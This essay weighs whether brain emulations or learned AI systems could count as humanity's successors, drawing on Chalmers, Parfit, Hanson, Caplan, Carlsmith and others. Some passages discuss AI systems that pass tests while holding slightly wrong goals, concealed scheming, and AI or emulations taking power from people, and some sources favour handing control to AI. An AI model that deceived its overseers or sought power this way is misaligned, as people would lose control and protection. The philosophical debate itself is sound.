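Chalmers gives one argument on each side of the question of whether an emulation would be the same person. In the argument against, a harmless scan of Dave produces an emulation, DigiDave, while the original, BioDave, lives on. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. But if DigiDave is not Dave while the brain survives, it is hard to see how destroying the brain could turn him into Dave. The argument concludes that a destructive upload kills Dave. A closest-continuer theorist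 can reply that destroying the brain does make the difference, because it removes the better candidate for being Dave. But then whether Dave survives as DigiDave depends on what happens to somebody else.

On the other side, suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. After one month he is surely still Dave, and the same goes for each later month. If he is the same person at every stage as at the one before, the fully uploaded Dave is Dave. To deny this, one has to say that a single replacement killed him or that he died by degrees, yet brains replace their own matter all the time and nobody thinks this kills people. Now suppose the process takes hours instead of years, and then seconds. At the limit, surgeons replace the whole brain at once, which is destructive uploading, and there is no obvious point along the way at which the result changes.

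Chalmers thinks the pessimist's best answer is that the intermediate stages preserve identity. Replacing a ship's planks one at a time leaves the same ship, while building a duplicate from scratch makes a new one. A pessimist can also argue that if instant uploading kills, and speed makes no difference, then gradual uploading kills too. Chalmers is reasonably confident that a person would survive gradual uploading. He leans towards thinking that they would also survive destructive uploading, but he would hesitate before trying it.

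### Two copies and a living original

Suppose the technicians start two emulations from Dave's harmless scan. A day later, BioDave has gone to work, the first emulation has read a novel, and the second has quarrelled with Dave's wife. All three remember Dave's childhood. If both emulations were Dave, they would be the same person, since two things identical to a third are identical to each other. But only one of them remembers the quarrel, so at most one can be Dave, and there is no reason to choose one over the other.

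While BioDave is alive, a closest-continuer theorist can easily say that he is Dave. But suppose the scan destroys Dave's brain and the technicians start both emulations. Neither is a closer continuer than the other, so the theorist seems forced to say that Dave no longer exists, although he would have survived if the technicians had started only one. This case doesn't require a scanner that leaves the brain intact, and once the scan is a file, starting two emulations is almost as easy as starting one.

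Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shaped most later work on this subject, thought that what matters in survival is psychological continuity and connection, which he called relation R, rather than identity. Relation R consists of psychological connections, such as a memory of an event or an intention that someone later carries out, and of overlapping chains of such connections over time. Parfit wrote about teleporters and divided brains, and Chalmers applies the idea to uploading. Dave stands in this relation to BioDave and to both emulations, even though he cannot be identical to all three, so on Parfit's view people should stop caring which one is Dave. If having one such successor is about as good as ordinary survival, then having three cannot be as bad as death.

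Direct connections, unlike identity, come in degrees, so how much is lost when someone deletes a copy depends on how long it has been running. A minute after copying, it has very little that the other copies lack. After thirty years, deleting it destroys memories, friendships and plans that nobody else shares, and looks much like any other death. People who favour emulation disagree about this. McKenzie and colleagues report that some regard each copy as a distinct person from the moment it starts, so that ending it is always a death. Others think identity lies mostly in memories, so that deleting a copy might be permissible if its memories survive elsewhere.

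Parfit's view also leaves practical questions open. Chalmers asks whether DigiDave would have the same rights as BioDave, and finds the question uncomfortable. If three people have equally good claims to be Dave's continuation, they cannot each own all of his house, and a court could not settle who owns it by finding out which of them is really Dave.

| | Destructive scan | Non-destructive scan | Gradual replacement |
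|---|---|---|---|
| Biological theory | Dave dies | Dave survives as the biological original | Dave probably dies, though it is hard to say when |
| Psychological theory | Dave survives if there is one emulation | Original and emulation both have a claim | Dave survives |
| Closest-continuer theory | Dave survives if there is one emulation | Dave survives as the original | Dave survives |
| Parfit's view | What matters survives in every emulation | What matters survives in the original and every emulation | What matters survives |

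### Heirs who are someone else

An emulation can count as a descendant before any of this is settled. Children are their parents' descendants even though the parents do not survive as them. Succession depends on whether a kind of mind carries on. Someone who thinks that a destructive scan kills Dave can still agree that the emulation has his memories, sense of humour and loyalties. They would see it as a new person with an unusual birth, which makes it more like an ordinary descendant than it would be if it were Dave himself.

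The view that an emulation would not be the same person matters more for how the first emulations come about. If the scan kills the person, asking for volunteers is much harder to justify, and most volunteers will be people who expect to survive it. A practitioner surveyed by McKenzie and colleagues pointed out that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would remain enthusiastic. A society founded by such people would agree almost unanimously that people survive uploading, but their agreement would not be evidence that they were right.

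A failure of consciousness would be more serious. An unconscious emulation of Dave would pay his debts, tell his jokes and argue for his politics, but it would feel nothing. Most people would probably not consider a world of such emulations a continuation of humanity, because much of what they hope to pass on is the chance to live conscious lives. Someone who cares only that human projects and institutions continue might accept it. The emulations would insist that they were conscious either way, so people would have to rely on theory and intuition, as they do when they doubt that learned AI systems are conscious.

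### What people believe about uploading

The 2020 PhilPapers survey asked academic philosophers whether someone whose brain is replaced by a digital emulation survives or dies. Of the about 1,000 who answered, 54.2% accepted or leaned towards death, 27.5% accepted or leaned towards survival, and 18.4% gave another answer. Answers were much more evenly split on whether someone survives a teletransporter that rebuilds them from new matter, with 40.1% for death and 35.2% for survival. The survey invited 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 (23%) completed it.

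The teletransporter produces a living human body, so few philosophers would doubt that whoever steps out is conscious. Doubts about whether an emulation would be conscious may therefore explain part of the gap. In the same survey, functionalism was the most popular theory of consciousness, but only 33% accepted or leaned towards it. About 39% thought that some future AI systems would be conscious, and 27% rejected this. The uploading question did not separate doubts about consciousness from doubts about identity, so we cannot tell from the majority for death how many philosophers think that an emulation would lack a mind.

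Philosophers' answers also vary with their theory of identity. Chalmers reports that in an earlier round of the survey, in 2009, those who held a psychological theory favoured survival over death in the teletransporter by 67% to 22%, while those who held a biological theory favoured death by 70% to 12%.

People with a personal stake are more optimistic. Between April and June 2025, McKenzie and colleagues sent their questionnaire to 46 people who work or have worked in biostasis, and 22 replied. They asked respondents to imagine an emulation done as well as possible, as a way of reviving themselves or, if they had no interest in biostasis, someone they knew who had signed up for it. Sixteen (73%) at least leaned towards expecting genuine revival with continuity of experience, and 13 of those mostly or fully expected it. Five (23%) leaned or came down against, and one was unsure. The sample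 was small, and the researchers recruited it through a conference and their own contacts. McKenzie and colleagues also cite a survey of cryonicists, who arrange to have their bodies or brains frozen after death, in which about half thought an emulation would be them in the ways that matter.

Psychologists have asked the wider public a different question, whether uploading is morally acceptable. Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018), in *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, ran four studies with 952 people in the United States and Finland. Participants read a story, based on Moravec's, in which a scientist puts nano-machines into his own body, and they replace his neurons one at a time and copy them to a computer. His body goes limp, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants then rated statements about him, such as that he had acted in a morally correct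 way.

In a library near Helsinki, 160 visitors read versions of the story in which the scientist moved into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. Their approval did not differ significantly between versions, but with about 40 people per version, the study could have missed a modest effect. In a second experiment with 221 visitors, it did not matter whether the scientist's heart stopped along with his brain, or whether the story described how he felt afterwards.

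The readers' own attitudes predicted their approval of uploading better. People who cared about moral purity approved less in all four studies, and those who were easily disgusted by sexual matters approved less in both studies that measured it. Science fiction fans approved more throughout. People who feared death also approved more, but that link weakened once the researchers controlled for disgust. Laakasuo and colleagues concluded that people see uploading as extending life rather than dying, partly because those who condemned suicide approved of uploading more. But they also say that high scores on their suicide scale mean approval of suicide, which would reverse that finding, so this part of the evidence is weak.

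The same group studied how beliefs about the soul relate to these judgments in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023), giving a similar story to 1,007 people recruited online. Average approval on a 1-to-7 scale was 4.58 among those who thought consciousness ends at death, 4.21 among the uncertain, and 3.91 among those who believed it outlives the body. People who felt strongly that their lives mattered in the larger scheme of things also approved somewhat less. These are correlations, and the differences are modest.

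The researchers had the scientist's body die so that readers would not think of two copies of the same mind, and they told readers that he woke up in the computer. Readers therefore did not have to consider branching or whether the emulation was conscious. They were judging a man who escaped from his body, which is easier to approve of than a copy that outlives its original or a machine that may feel nothing.

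## Why do many who would accept emulations as descendants reject learned AI systems?

Writers have defended accepting only emulations, only learned AI systems, both, or neither as descendants. Hanson would accept both emulations and AI in general. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, accepts only emulations. Its author doubts that anything except an emulation could fully share a person's values, and would rather live among competing human emulations than let an AI company build "a benevolent machine god".

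In *3. Uploading*, another LessWrong post, Roger Dearnaley prefers a well-aligned AI, one that wants only what is good for people. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), similarly argues for AI over human decision-makers in general. The economist Bryan Caplan (in a series of posts on Econlib) and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel (in The Intrinsic Perspective's *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, 2022) accept neither kind of successor.

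| | Accepts learned AI systems, if well made | Rejects learned AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts emulations | Hanson | *Alignment as uploading with more steps* |
| Rejects emulations, or trusts them less | Dearnaley; Bentham's Bulldog (comparing AI with people in general) | Caplan; Hoel |

The people in the bottom row are not all hostile to emulations. Caplan hopes that Hanson's age of emulations arrives, because he expects it to make biological humans rich, but he denies that the emulations would be anyone's descendants. Dearnaley thinks emulations would deserve human rights, but he objects to giving them superhuman power. He proposes one vote for each person who once had a body, shared among that person's copies.

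Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is among the best-known opponents of building superintelligent AI now. Yet Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* quotes him as saying that he does not mind being replaced by a better organism, but "I'm concerned that the organism won't be better." He also said that he would give up all of humanity if that were the only way, and a reliable way, to get superintelligences that care about each other and have fun, though he does not think we face that choice. So he objects to AI as engineers now build it, but in principle he belongs with Hanson. The Truthdig essay calls this view "digital eugenics" and rejects both emulations and AI successors on the ground that our species is an end in itself.

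### Caplan against Hanson

Hanson tells readers of *The Age of Em* that the book is about the lives of their descendants. Caplan objected in June 2016 that to him, and he believed to almost everyone else, "descendants" means biological humans. Hanson had said that he would leave the philosophy of mind aside, but Caplan thought the whole book assumed that emulations are as human as anyone, citing how little it covered biological people. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, a short summary of his criticisms on Bet On It, he estimated that about 2% of the book was about biological people and thought a neutral author would have given them half.

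Hanson replied that he needed ordinary words such as "people" to write a readable book, and that very little happens to biological humans during the age of emulations, which he expects to last only a year or two for them. In the next round on Econlib, Caplan found the second claim bizarre, since on Hanson's account biological humans become fabulously rich almost overnight. He wanted to know how happy they would be, how many children they would have, and what would become of politics and religion. He thought ignoring biological humans made sense only if emulations were literally conscious.

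Caplan then asked Hanson, again on Econlib, to rate three things from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise): Earth as it is, the age of emulations as the book describes it, and the same age if it ended in human extinction within a year. Hanson said that his values had no bearing on the quality of his forecasts. He took the question to be about the value of the whole future, so he read "Earth as it is" as a future in which people never develop emulations or any other AI and eventually die out naturally. He gave that future a 2, reaching the age of emulations a 5, and reaching it but losing all biological humans a year later a 4.9.

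On these scores, reaching emulations adds 3 points and the extinction of biological humans subtracts 0.1. But Hanson explained his score of 5 by saying that a civilisation with emulations has a decent chance of continuing further. Some of the 3 points may therefore be for a longer future, whoever lives in it, so the scores do not show how he would compare one emulated life with one biological life.

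Caplan was appalled, and replied on Econlib that human extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened and that an infinite population of emulations would not make up for it. He was sure that Hanson would be horrified to see robots kill everyone he knew, and could not understand why Hanson saw no need to reconcile that horror with his optimism about the distant future. Hanson answered in the comments that a tenth of a point is a huge harm on a scale that covers the whole future. He added that Caplan's horror made sense only to people who think moral value requires a body made of atoms with eight protons (oxygen, which makes up most of a person's weight). He called this view "a bizarrely numerological moral theory".

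Hanson's joke works against anyone who thinks flesh gives a life its value, but Caplan doesn't need that view. He also doubts that a simulation would be conscious, and if he is right, a world of emulations would have no conscious inhabitants. Someone could also simply prefer their own kind. *Why I am not a successionist*, a LessWrong post, grants that it would be hard to justify restricting moral value to biological humans. It opposes replacement by AI anyway, based on the same sort of preference that people have for their own families, and that preference doesn't depend on chemistry.

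Hanson's third score also combines two losses, the end of a kind of creature and the deaths of billions of people. A reader named Jared suggested a case that separates them, in which everyone wakes up tomorrow inside a computer, mentally unchanged, and robot bodies cost almost nothing. If people survive uploading, nobody has died. Anyone who still finds this nearly as bad as extinction must care about biological bodies themselves or doubt that the people in the computer are conscious.

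Caplan also argued that emulations would in practice differ only modestly from other AI, which would make the choice between them matter less. He expected employers, who would decide whom to copy, to choose "the most 'robot-like' humans", humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. He thought talk of emulations' love lives was silly. Hanson thought emulations were best compared with the few hundred most productive people alive today, who are creative and take initiative.

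Hanson and Caplan never settled who would be copied. In *My Questions For Bryan*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson asked Caplan to judge his book by the scope and accuracy of its forecasts, compared with what standard academic theories would predict. Caplan replied on Econlib, placing Hanson at the 20th percentile of social science professors for accuracy and at least the 99th for number of forecasts. He said he scored accuracy low because everything depends on who is emulated, which no standard theory predicts.

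### Consciousness

The simplest reason to treat the two kinds of mind differently is that the person who was scanned was conscious. Someone only has to believe that copying preserved whatever produced that person's experience to conclude that the emulation is conscious too. A trained network isn't a copy of a conscious person, so believing that it is conscious requires a theory of which systems have experiences, and no such theory is generally accepted. Even a convinced functionalist can therefore be confident that an emulation is conscious and have no idea whether a language model is.

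An emulation's statements about itself are also better evidence of what it feels than a language model's are. If an emulation says that its back hurts, the words come from the same kind of process that would have produced them in the original person. A language model has learned from human writing how people describe back pain, so it could produce the same sentence whether or not it felt anything.

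In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander worries that the permanent loss of consciousness from the universe might be a total loss. If we are lucky, consciousness comes with information processing in general and any mind able to outcompete us will have it, but it may be that only a few kinds of useful processing produce it. He notes that consciousness in people seems closely linked to brain waves and that existing AI systems have nothing resembling them. An emulation detailed enough to reproduce the timing of the brain's neurons would at least have the corresponding patterns of activity.

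Hoel does not think consciousness favours emulations so clearly. He relies on John Searle's story of a man in a room who answers messages in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding a word. Hoel reports that fewer than 18% of philosophers in the 2020 PhilPapers survey thought such a room understands Chinese. He concludes that AI systems and uploaded brains alike might behave intelligently but feel nothing, and that we should regard any that do as "abominations".

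Hoel's arguments are stronger against learned AI systems than against emulations. He and Johannes Kleiner argue that if a theory defines consciousness by a system's behaviour alone, no experiment could refute it. But few people who trust emulations hold such a theory. They think experience depends on the brain's internal organisation, which an emulation copies and a chatbot does not. To reject emulations as well, Hoel has to rely on theories such as integrated information theory, which hold that the physical hardware matters.

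Consciousness therefore distinguishes emulations from learned AI systems for functionalists, but not for people who think experience requires living tissue or special hardware. The distinction also rests on evidence, and a good theory of consciousness could remove it by showing that some trained networks are conscious. This reason for preferring emulations depends on how they think, not on their values, so an emulation of a murderer would be as good a candidate for consciousness as an emulation of a nurse.

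### Values

An emulation starts with the values of the person it copies, while engineers who train a network can only reward behaviour and hope it comes from the goals they wanted. This difference matters most to people who think a small mistake in a powerful system's goals would ruin the future, a thesis known as value fragility.

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by goals that inherit human morality in detail. He would be happy with a galaxy of strange beings who trade unimaginable goods and pursue pleasures he cannot understand. But he thinks such a future will come about only if the minds that build it want variety, want their discoveries to be real, and want someone to be there to enjoy them.

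Yudkowsky gives examples of minds that have nearly all of human morality but lack one part. A mind without boredom might replay a single excellent experience forever. A mind that valued the feeling of discovery, but did not care whether the discovery was real, could give itself that feeling forever and learn nothing. A mind that valued discovery but not experience might do brilliant science that nobody was there to enjoy. Yudkowsky thinks that in each case the one missing value is enough to make the whole future worthless.

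Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligent mind could repeat the same thing over and over without seeing it as pointless, because it is pointless only by human standards. Any mind that pursues a goal has to divide its effort between looking for better options and using the best one found so far. For most goals, the efficient policy is to search for a while and then repeat the best option. People enjoy novelty for its own sake because evolution happened to build them that way, and greater intelligence would not give a machine the same taste.

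The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, gives reasons to expect training to produce near misses like these. Failed predictions correct a system's false beliefs, but nothing corrects a slightly wrong goal in the same way. The system can behave well in every test and still want something different in situations the tests never covered.

The most formal version of the argument is called extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise for it. Let U(x) be the real value of an outcome x, and let V(x) be its value according to the system's slightly wrong goals. Among familiar outcomes, U and V rise and fall together, which is why the system passes its tests. A very powerful system searches a vastly larger set S of possible outcomes and picks the one with the highest V:

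x* = argmax V(x), over all x in S

If U and V are unrelated across most of S, choosing x* for its high V gives an expected U(x*) no better than the average of U over S. Most possible arrangements of matter are worthless, so the chosen future probably is too.

Carlsmith says this argument is not conclusive, because someone still has to show when and why U and V diverge. He quotes an analogy of Alexander's that makes the argument plausible. Moral theories agree about everyday cases, such as stealing from the poor, much as several train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area share a route from Balboa Park to West Oakland. Beyond West Oakland, one line ends in Richmond and another in Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map.

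The researcher Katja Grace doubts that training makes mistakes of the kind in Yudkowsky's examples. A face without a nose hardly looks like a face, but networks that learn to generate faces almost never leave out the nose. Learned errors tend to be small and spread out. This weakens the case for expecting an otherwise human mind that lacks boredom. Grace's argument is a weaker reply to extremal Goodhart, because a face generator produces typical faces rather than searching all possible images for the one that scores highest.

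*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions the assumption that AI systems will have alien or random preferences unless engineers make extraordinary efforts. Partly on the basis of a Twitter poll, its author suspects that this assumption is a large part of why many effective altruists expect little value from a future run by such systems. Bentham's Bulldog goes further and considers current models already friendlier and more reflective than people. But by the Goodhart argument, any system that passes its tests would give friendly answers to familiar questions, so such answers are weak evidence about how it would use enormous power.

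### Are other people's values close enough?

Carlsmith asks why value fragility, if it is a reason to fear AI systems, isn't also a reason to fear other people. Humans have similar bodies and genes and much the same upbringing, and AI systems don't share these similarities. But the Goodhart argument doesn't establish how small a difference in values must be to be safe, and nobody has shown that humans are similar enough to escape the problem.

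Some of the outcomes Yudkowsky gives as examples of fatal mistakes are ones that some people already want. Carlsmith has friends who would be content to repeat the best experience endlessly, or to live in blissful illusion. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians care about preventing suffering. They agree about most ordinary choices, but Carlsmith suggests that with unlimited power, the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second would leave it empty. Even two classical utilitarians might define pleasure slightly differently, and each would then see the other's universe as a waste. Selfishness is a more ordinary source of disagreement. Bob wants good things for Bob and Sally wants them for Sally, so even if they are otherwise alike, they disagree about who should get the galaxies.

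The fact that people would reflect on their values before acting doesn't distinguish them from AI systems. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, expects the first AI minds to have many conflicting drives, and their final goals to depend on how they happen to resolve the conflicts. Carlsmith replies that this is true of people too.

Let t be the largest difference in values that a future under extreme optimisation could tolerate and still be good. Someone who accepts every emulation and rejects every learned AI system on grounds of values must think that t is larger than the differences between people and smaller than the difference between people and any learned AI system. That is possible, because people may resemble each other much more than they resemble anything training could produce, but the Goodhart argument gives no reason to think so. If t is close to zero, an emulation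 of my neighbour would ruin the future by my standards, and only an emulation of me would do. If t is large enough to include my neighbour and a stranger from another culture, it might also include a learned AI system trained on the writing of both, depending on the system.

Carlsmith argues that the case where t is close to zero leads to an absurd conclusion. A person's values will shift if they read a book or fall in love, so not even their future self would be safe. He does not accept this conclusion, and expects that many people would do far better with the universe than a machine that turned it into paperclips, a standard example of a worthless goal.

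*Alignment as uploading with more steps* partly adopts this view and finds it attractive. It makes four claims. Weak upload sufficiency says that a typical emulation cares at least a little about its original. Strong upload sufficiency says that the two could have almost perfectly matching goals. Weak upload necessity says that it is very hard in practice to build a smarter agent that shares a typical person's goals unless the agent contains an emulation of that person. Strong upload necessity says that a perfectly aligned successor must be an emulation.

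The author is confident of the first claim, thinks that strong sufficiency roughly holds for some people, and finds strong necessity "reasonably plausible". This supports an emulation only for the person it copies, though, because the author does not believe in shared "human values", only in matching one agent to one person. Dave's emulation would suit Dave, but its likeness to him gives his neighbours no assurance about their own interests. The author would still like to live among competing emulations, and so must accept neighbours whose values differ. That makes it harder to rule out an AI neighbour whose values differ by a similar amount.

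### Ways to keep the difference

One defense of the preference for emulations is that people would come to agree if they knew more and thought for longer. Their final values would then be close even though their present ones are not, while learned AI systems, which start from somewhere else, might never reach those values. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended. It could be true of many people, since some moral disagreements shrink when people share facts. It is least likely to hold for selfish desires, because two people can know all the same facts and still each want the same house.

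Another defence is that people's selfish wants are limited. Once people have all the comfort they can use, they might spend the rest of their resources on more impartial goals, about which they disagree less. Such limits are plausible for food and houses, but less so for status, which people measure against one another. Carlsmith adds that if limited wants make people safe, engineers could try to give AI systems limited wants too.

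Carlsmith thinks much of the apparent danger comes from assuming that one agent takes control of everything and optimises without limit. People have never had identical values, and they get along partly because laws, rival powers and the need to trade prevent any one of them from taking such control. If power is balanced, emulations and learned AI systems might both be tolerable without sharing our exact values. But a balance among AI systems would not help much if none of them cared about people. He compares this to a world of machines that each want to make a different item of office stationery. People, or other minds that care about good things, would need enough power to protect those things.

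A commenter on Carlsmith's essay disputes the argument's underlying fear that adding powerful beings with different values would make the world worse for us. If it did, the commenter argues, ordinary population growth would too, since every baby reduces each living person's share of power. The commenter doubts that anyone would be better off with 800 million people on Earth than with 8 billion, or that we would be worse off among 80 billion agents, nine in ten of them AI. The comparison assumes that newcomers join the existing society, and the commenter admits that it could fail if AI systems were warlike, stayed outside our culture or united against people. Babies also grow up among people who teach and love them, which gives us a reason to trust them that would not automatically apply to emulations or learned AI systems.

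Dearnaley denies that emulations have any advantage on values. He points out that having human desires is different from wanting other people's desires to be met, and that locks and police exist because people don't want the latter very much. An emulation would want food, status and safety for itself and its family. A fully aligned AI would want nothing for itself and would value its own survival only as a way to go on helping others. Dearnaley compares it to an angel and says that even the best human parents fall short of it. In his view, emulations would have the same self-interest that makes people risky, and superhuman power would make them more dangerous. The same problem arises when emulated minds have to share a society with everyone else.

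Bentham's Bulldog also does not want to pass on present human values unchanged. If there are moral truths, people today have probably got some of them badly wrong, and a future that preserved their errors could lose most of its possible value. Bentham's Bulldog therefore favours AI systems that change their values in response to good arguments. Before people hand over power, they should have evidence that the systems are not scheming, reason well about ethics, have fairly stable preferences, and have made good decisions in lower-stakes roles, such as running a company. These conditions are sensible, but a mind free to revise its values could abandon the ones that made people trust it. Someone who believes in value fragility would have little reason to accept that risk.

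### Recognisable lives

People can also favour emulations because they can imagine the lives that emulations would lead. Alexander's essay on which AI successors he could accept begins with a 2015 argument in which Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life, and Musk replied that he was pro-human. Alexander thought he could side with either man, depending on the AI. He imagines one future in which AI systems have hopes, factions, monuments and art that we could not follow, and remember us fondly as they settle the galaxy, and another in which an unconscious machine kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips.

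His conditions describe what makes the first story better. The successors should be conscious, distinct individuals with art, science, philosophy and curiosity, and they should not take over by force.

Individuality favours emulations over learned AI systems only at first. A newly scanned person is one person with his own past, but a thousand copies of him may act more like a single organization than like separate people. Alexander points out that AI models already run as millions of separate instances, and that it is unclear whether a society of them would be more like a nation or a hive mind. The same question will apply to emulations once they are copied.

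Art and curiosity favour emulations more strongly. Any capable mind will study physics if physics helps it get what it wants. Music may be a side effect of how the human brain works, and much art may come from people's wish to show off to each other. Alexander thinks engineers or selection could remove such traits from an AI by ruthlessly optimising it for one goal. An emulation has them from the start. A learned AI system can compose songs because it was trained on songs people wrote, but we cannot infer from this whether it would keep composing if no person wanted to listen.

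The objection to taking power by force applies to emulations as much as to learned AI systems. Alexander imagines that scientists detect an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth. He thinks that even Page would want humanity to fight back, however advanced and conscious the aliens were. Most people would say the same about a fleet of emulations. The objection would not apply to AI systems that came to hold power peacefully, while respecting people's lives, liberty and property.

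Alexander also considers whether people could stay involved by merging with AI, and expects that by default they won't. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, teams of a grandmaster and a program could beat programs alone, but after that the human added nothing. Rewiring a brain thoroughly enough to keep up might leave little of the person, so merging is not an easy way to combine the continuity of an emulation and the abilities of a learned system.

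Hoel uses Shakespeare to test whether the lives in a future civilisation would be recognisable. He asks whether it would still contain anything Shakespeare wrote about, such as lovers, rivals, and parents and children, and whether its members could still appreciate the plays. A newly created emulation would pass if it were conscious, since it would remember its own parents and quarrels. A language model can discuss *King Lear* at length, but Hoel would not count this as appreciation if the model felt nothing. He compares such a model to a wall with "I LOVE SHAKESPEARE" painted on it. A later society of emulations with no births, childhood or old age would also struggle to pass, even if all its members were conscious and still admired the plays.

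A recognisably human life depends partly on how people think and partly on what they value. Boredom, jokes and a feeling for music come from how the human mind works, while loyalty to friends and love of family are values. An emulation starts with all of these, but it may have fewer chances to express them in a society where nobody grows up or grows old.

### Predictability

People have thousands of years of experience with human motives but only a few years with language models. Anna Salamon's 2011 abstract, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, reports an informal poll at a workshop linked to the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI. The vast majority of participants thought emulation would be a safer way to reach human-level machine intelligence. Salamon's reason for optimism is that psychologists already know a good deal about people, so developers could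 choose suitable candidates to emulate and design institutions that give emulations good reasons to cooperate. She also thought that emulations, as software, could run fast and in many copies, and so help monitor less humanlike AI systems that came later.

This is an advantage over learned AI systems, but it does not show that emulations would be safe or that their predictability would last. In a talk, Salamon called emulation "not a stable resting point", though she thought it might help people build safe AI.

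Caplan used the same familiarity with human motives to argue that humanlike emulations would be dangerous. He thought biological humans would stay in charge if machines had a robot's psychology, but that machines with a human psychology would probably do terrible things to the first people they met. Hanson hoped that emulations would leave biological humans alone, much as working people let retired people keep their savings, because everyone relies on the same laws. Caplan replied that emulations would run so fast that they would live through thousands of years in one of ours. If that is 100 generations, and each has a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance that at least one does so within the year is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%.

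This result assumes that each generation has the same small chance of breaking the peace, independent of the others. But a fast society might settle into stable habits, or it might forget its ties to biological humans and grow more hostile, as Caplan expected. Hanson replied that he had offered only "a reasonable hope" and could say little about what would follow the first year or two. Neither had much experience to draw on, because humans have never lived at a thousand times normal speed alongside a slower species that owns most of the wealth.

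Learned AI systems could also become more predictable. Developers can test one on millions of tasks, rerun it from exactly the same state, and follow its record for years. They could do much of this with an emulation too, if they were willing to treat a person that way. As the record grows, developers can rely partly on experience with the AI system itself instead of experience with human nature, at least in situations like those already tested. So predictability favours emulations most at the beginning, while learned AI systems are unfamiliar.

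To predict what a mind will do, we need it to think like a human, but we don't need it to have good values. We can often guess what a greedy person will do, and guard against it, because we understand greed.

### When thinking and values conflict

An emulation resembles people in both how it thinks and what it wants, so it is easy to overlook that these two similarities affect the choice of successor differently. Suppose people had to choose between an emulation of Joseph Stalin and a learned AI system that had spent decades caring for people, but whose reasoning nobody could follow. The emulation would be more likely to be conscious, and historians could say a good deal about what it would do. Almost everyone would still choose the AI system. Humanlike thinking is therefore not enough to make a good successor, and people who favour emulations must be assuming that they would get to choose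 whom to copy.

The choice is harder if the emulation is of an ordinary person, fairly kind and somewhat selfish. Dearnaley would still want the AI system in charge, because he wants a guardian to keep everyone else safe. Someone who wants an heir might prefer the emulation, because Dearnaley's ideal AI wants nothing for itself and so would have no ambitions, favourite people or private jokes of its own. It could protect a future full of lives like ours, but it would not live such a life itself.

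## Are learned AI systems our descendants too?

Hanson thinks that people who would welcome emulations have no good reason to reject learned AI systems. He wrote in Quillette in August 2023 that future human-level AIs would be "literally our descendants", and that fighting them for being strange would be "a huge evolutionary mistake". On this view, both emulations and learned AI systems are our descendants, though emulations are more closely related to us.

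### What makes something a descendant

Hanson takes the word "descendant" from the general theory of Darwinian selection, which covers more than living things. Things that tend to cause later things that resemble them and have the same tendency will spread wherever they can, and Hanson calls the later ones descendants. DNA is only one way of passing on the resemblance. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, on Overcoming Bias, he counts people who pick up your habits and also your future self, which is a similar later thing that you caused. He gives most weight to the creation of new things.

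He accepts some odd results. If you kick a pebble into other pebbles, the ones that roll off in the same direction are technically your descendants, though not valuable ones, because they share almost nothing with you and friction soon stops them. A computer virus that copies itself makes a longer lineage, and one that can vary its copies might make an even longer one. If you write a novel, the novel is your descendant, and so are the writers it influences and the books they write, though novels depend on people to reproduce much more than people depend on novels.

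This definition is broad enough to include pebbles as well as learned AI systems, so Hanson's case depends on how much those systems inherit from us. In the Quillette article, he defines your "genes" as whatever parts of you code for your behaviour and your descendants' behaviour. He argues that for at least the last ten thousand years most human genes, in this sense, have been in culture. People want AI systems that can share their world, so they are giving them tendencies to value such things as love, art, law and liberty. Those systems will help build later ones and will tend to pass on the same features.

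Hanson then argues that evolved creatures are wary of rivals who live alongside them, even similar ones, but indulge their descendants, even very different ones. He called these attitudes "rivalry" and "nurture" in *AI Is Like Our Descendants* (2024), an article for Reason magazine. Human-level AIs did not exist when he wrote, so in his view they could not yet be anyone's rivals, and nurture was the right attitude. He compares people who fear AI to someone who wants to ban space travel because people living in space might one day outnumber and kill the people on Earth. He says it might make sense to take sides once both groups exist, but before then there is no general evolutionary reason to favour one kind of descendant over another.

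With that concession, the argument holds only for a limited time. AI systems can already do software tasks that take a skilled person a day, so people and capable AIs have begun to live side by side. Hanson could reply that parents and children also live side by side, and that being born doesn't make a child a rival. But some children do become rivals. A king's eldest son is his heir and may also be the person most likely to depose him, so the king can't judge whether he is safe just by knowing that the prince is his descendant.

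### Which descendants to indulge

Hanson thinks some descendants deserve more indulgence than others. To him, the most deserving are those who inherit more features from you, most need your support, do least harm to your other descendants, and seem likely to reproduce and spread in many circumstances. He thinks advanced AIs will probably do well by these criteria, but he does not compare them with emulations or score any of the three kinds of descendant below.

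| | Biological child | Emulation | Learned AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherits your features | Half your genes and much of your culture | Nearly your whole mind, if you were the person scanned; otherwise what people have in common | Some of what you and millions of others wrote down |
| Needs your support | For many years | Needs hardware, power and legal protection, but starts as an adult | Needs developers, chips and power, for now |
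| Spares your other descendants | Usually | Uncertain, since it has human motives and could run much faster than people | Disputed |
| Likely to spread widely | Where people can live and want children | Wherever there are computers, but nobody can make one yet | Wherever there are computers, and it already runs in millions of copies |

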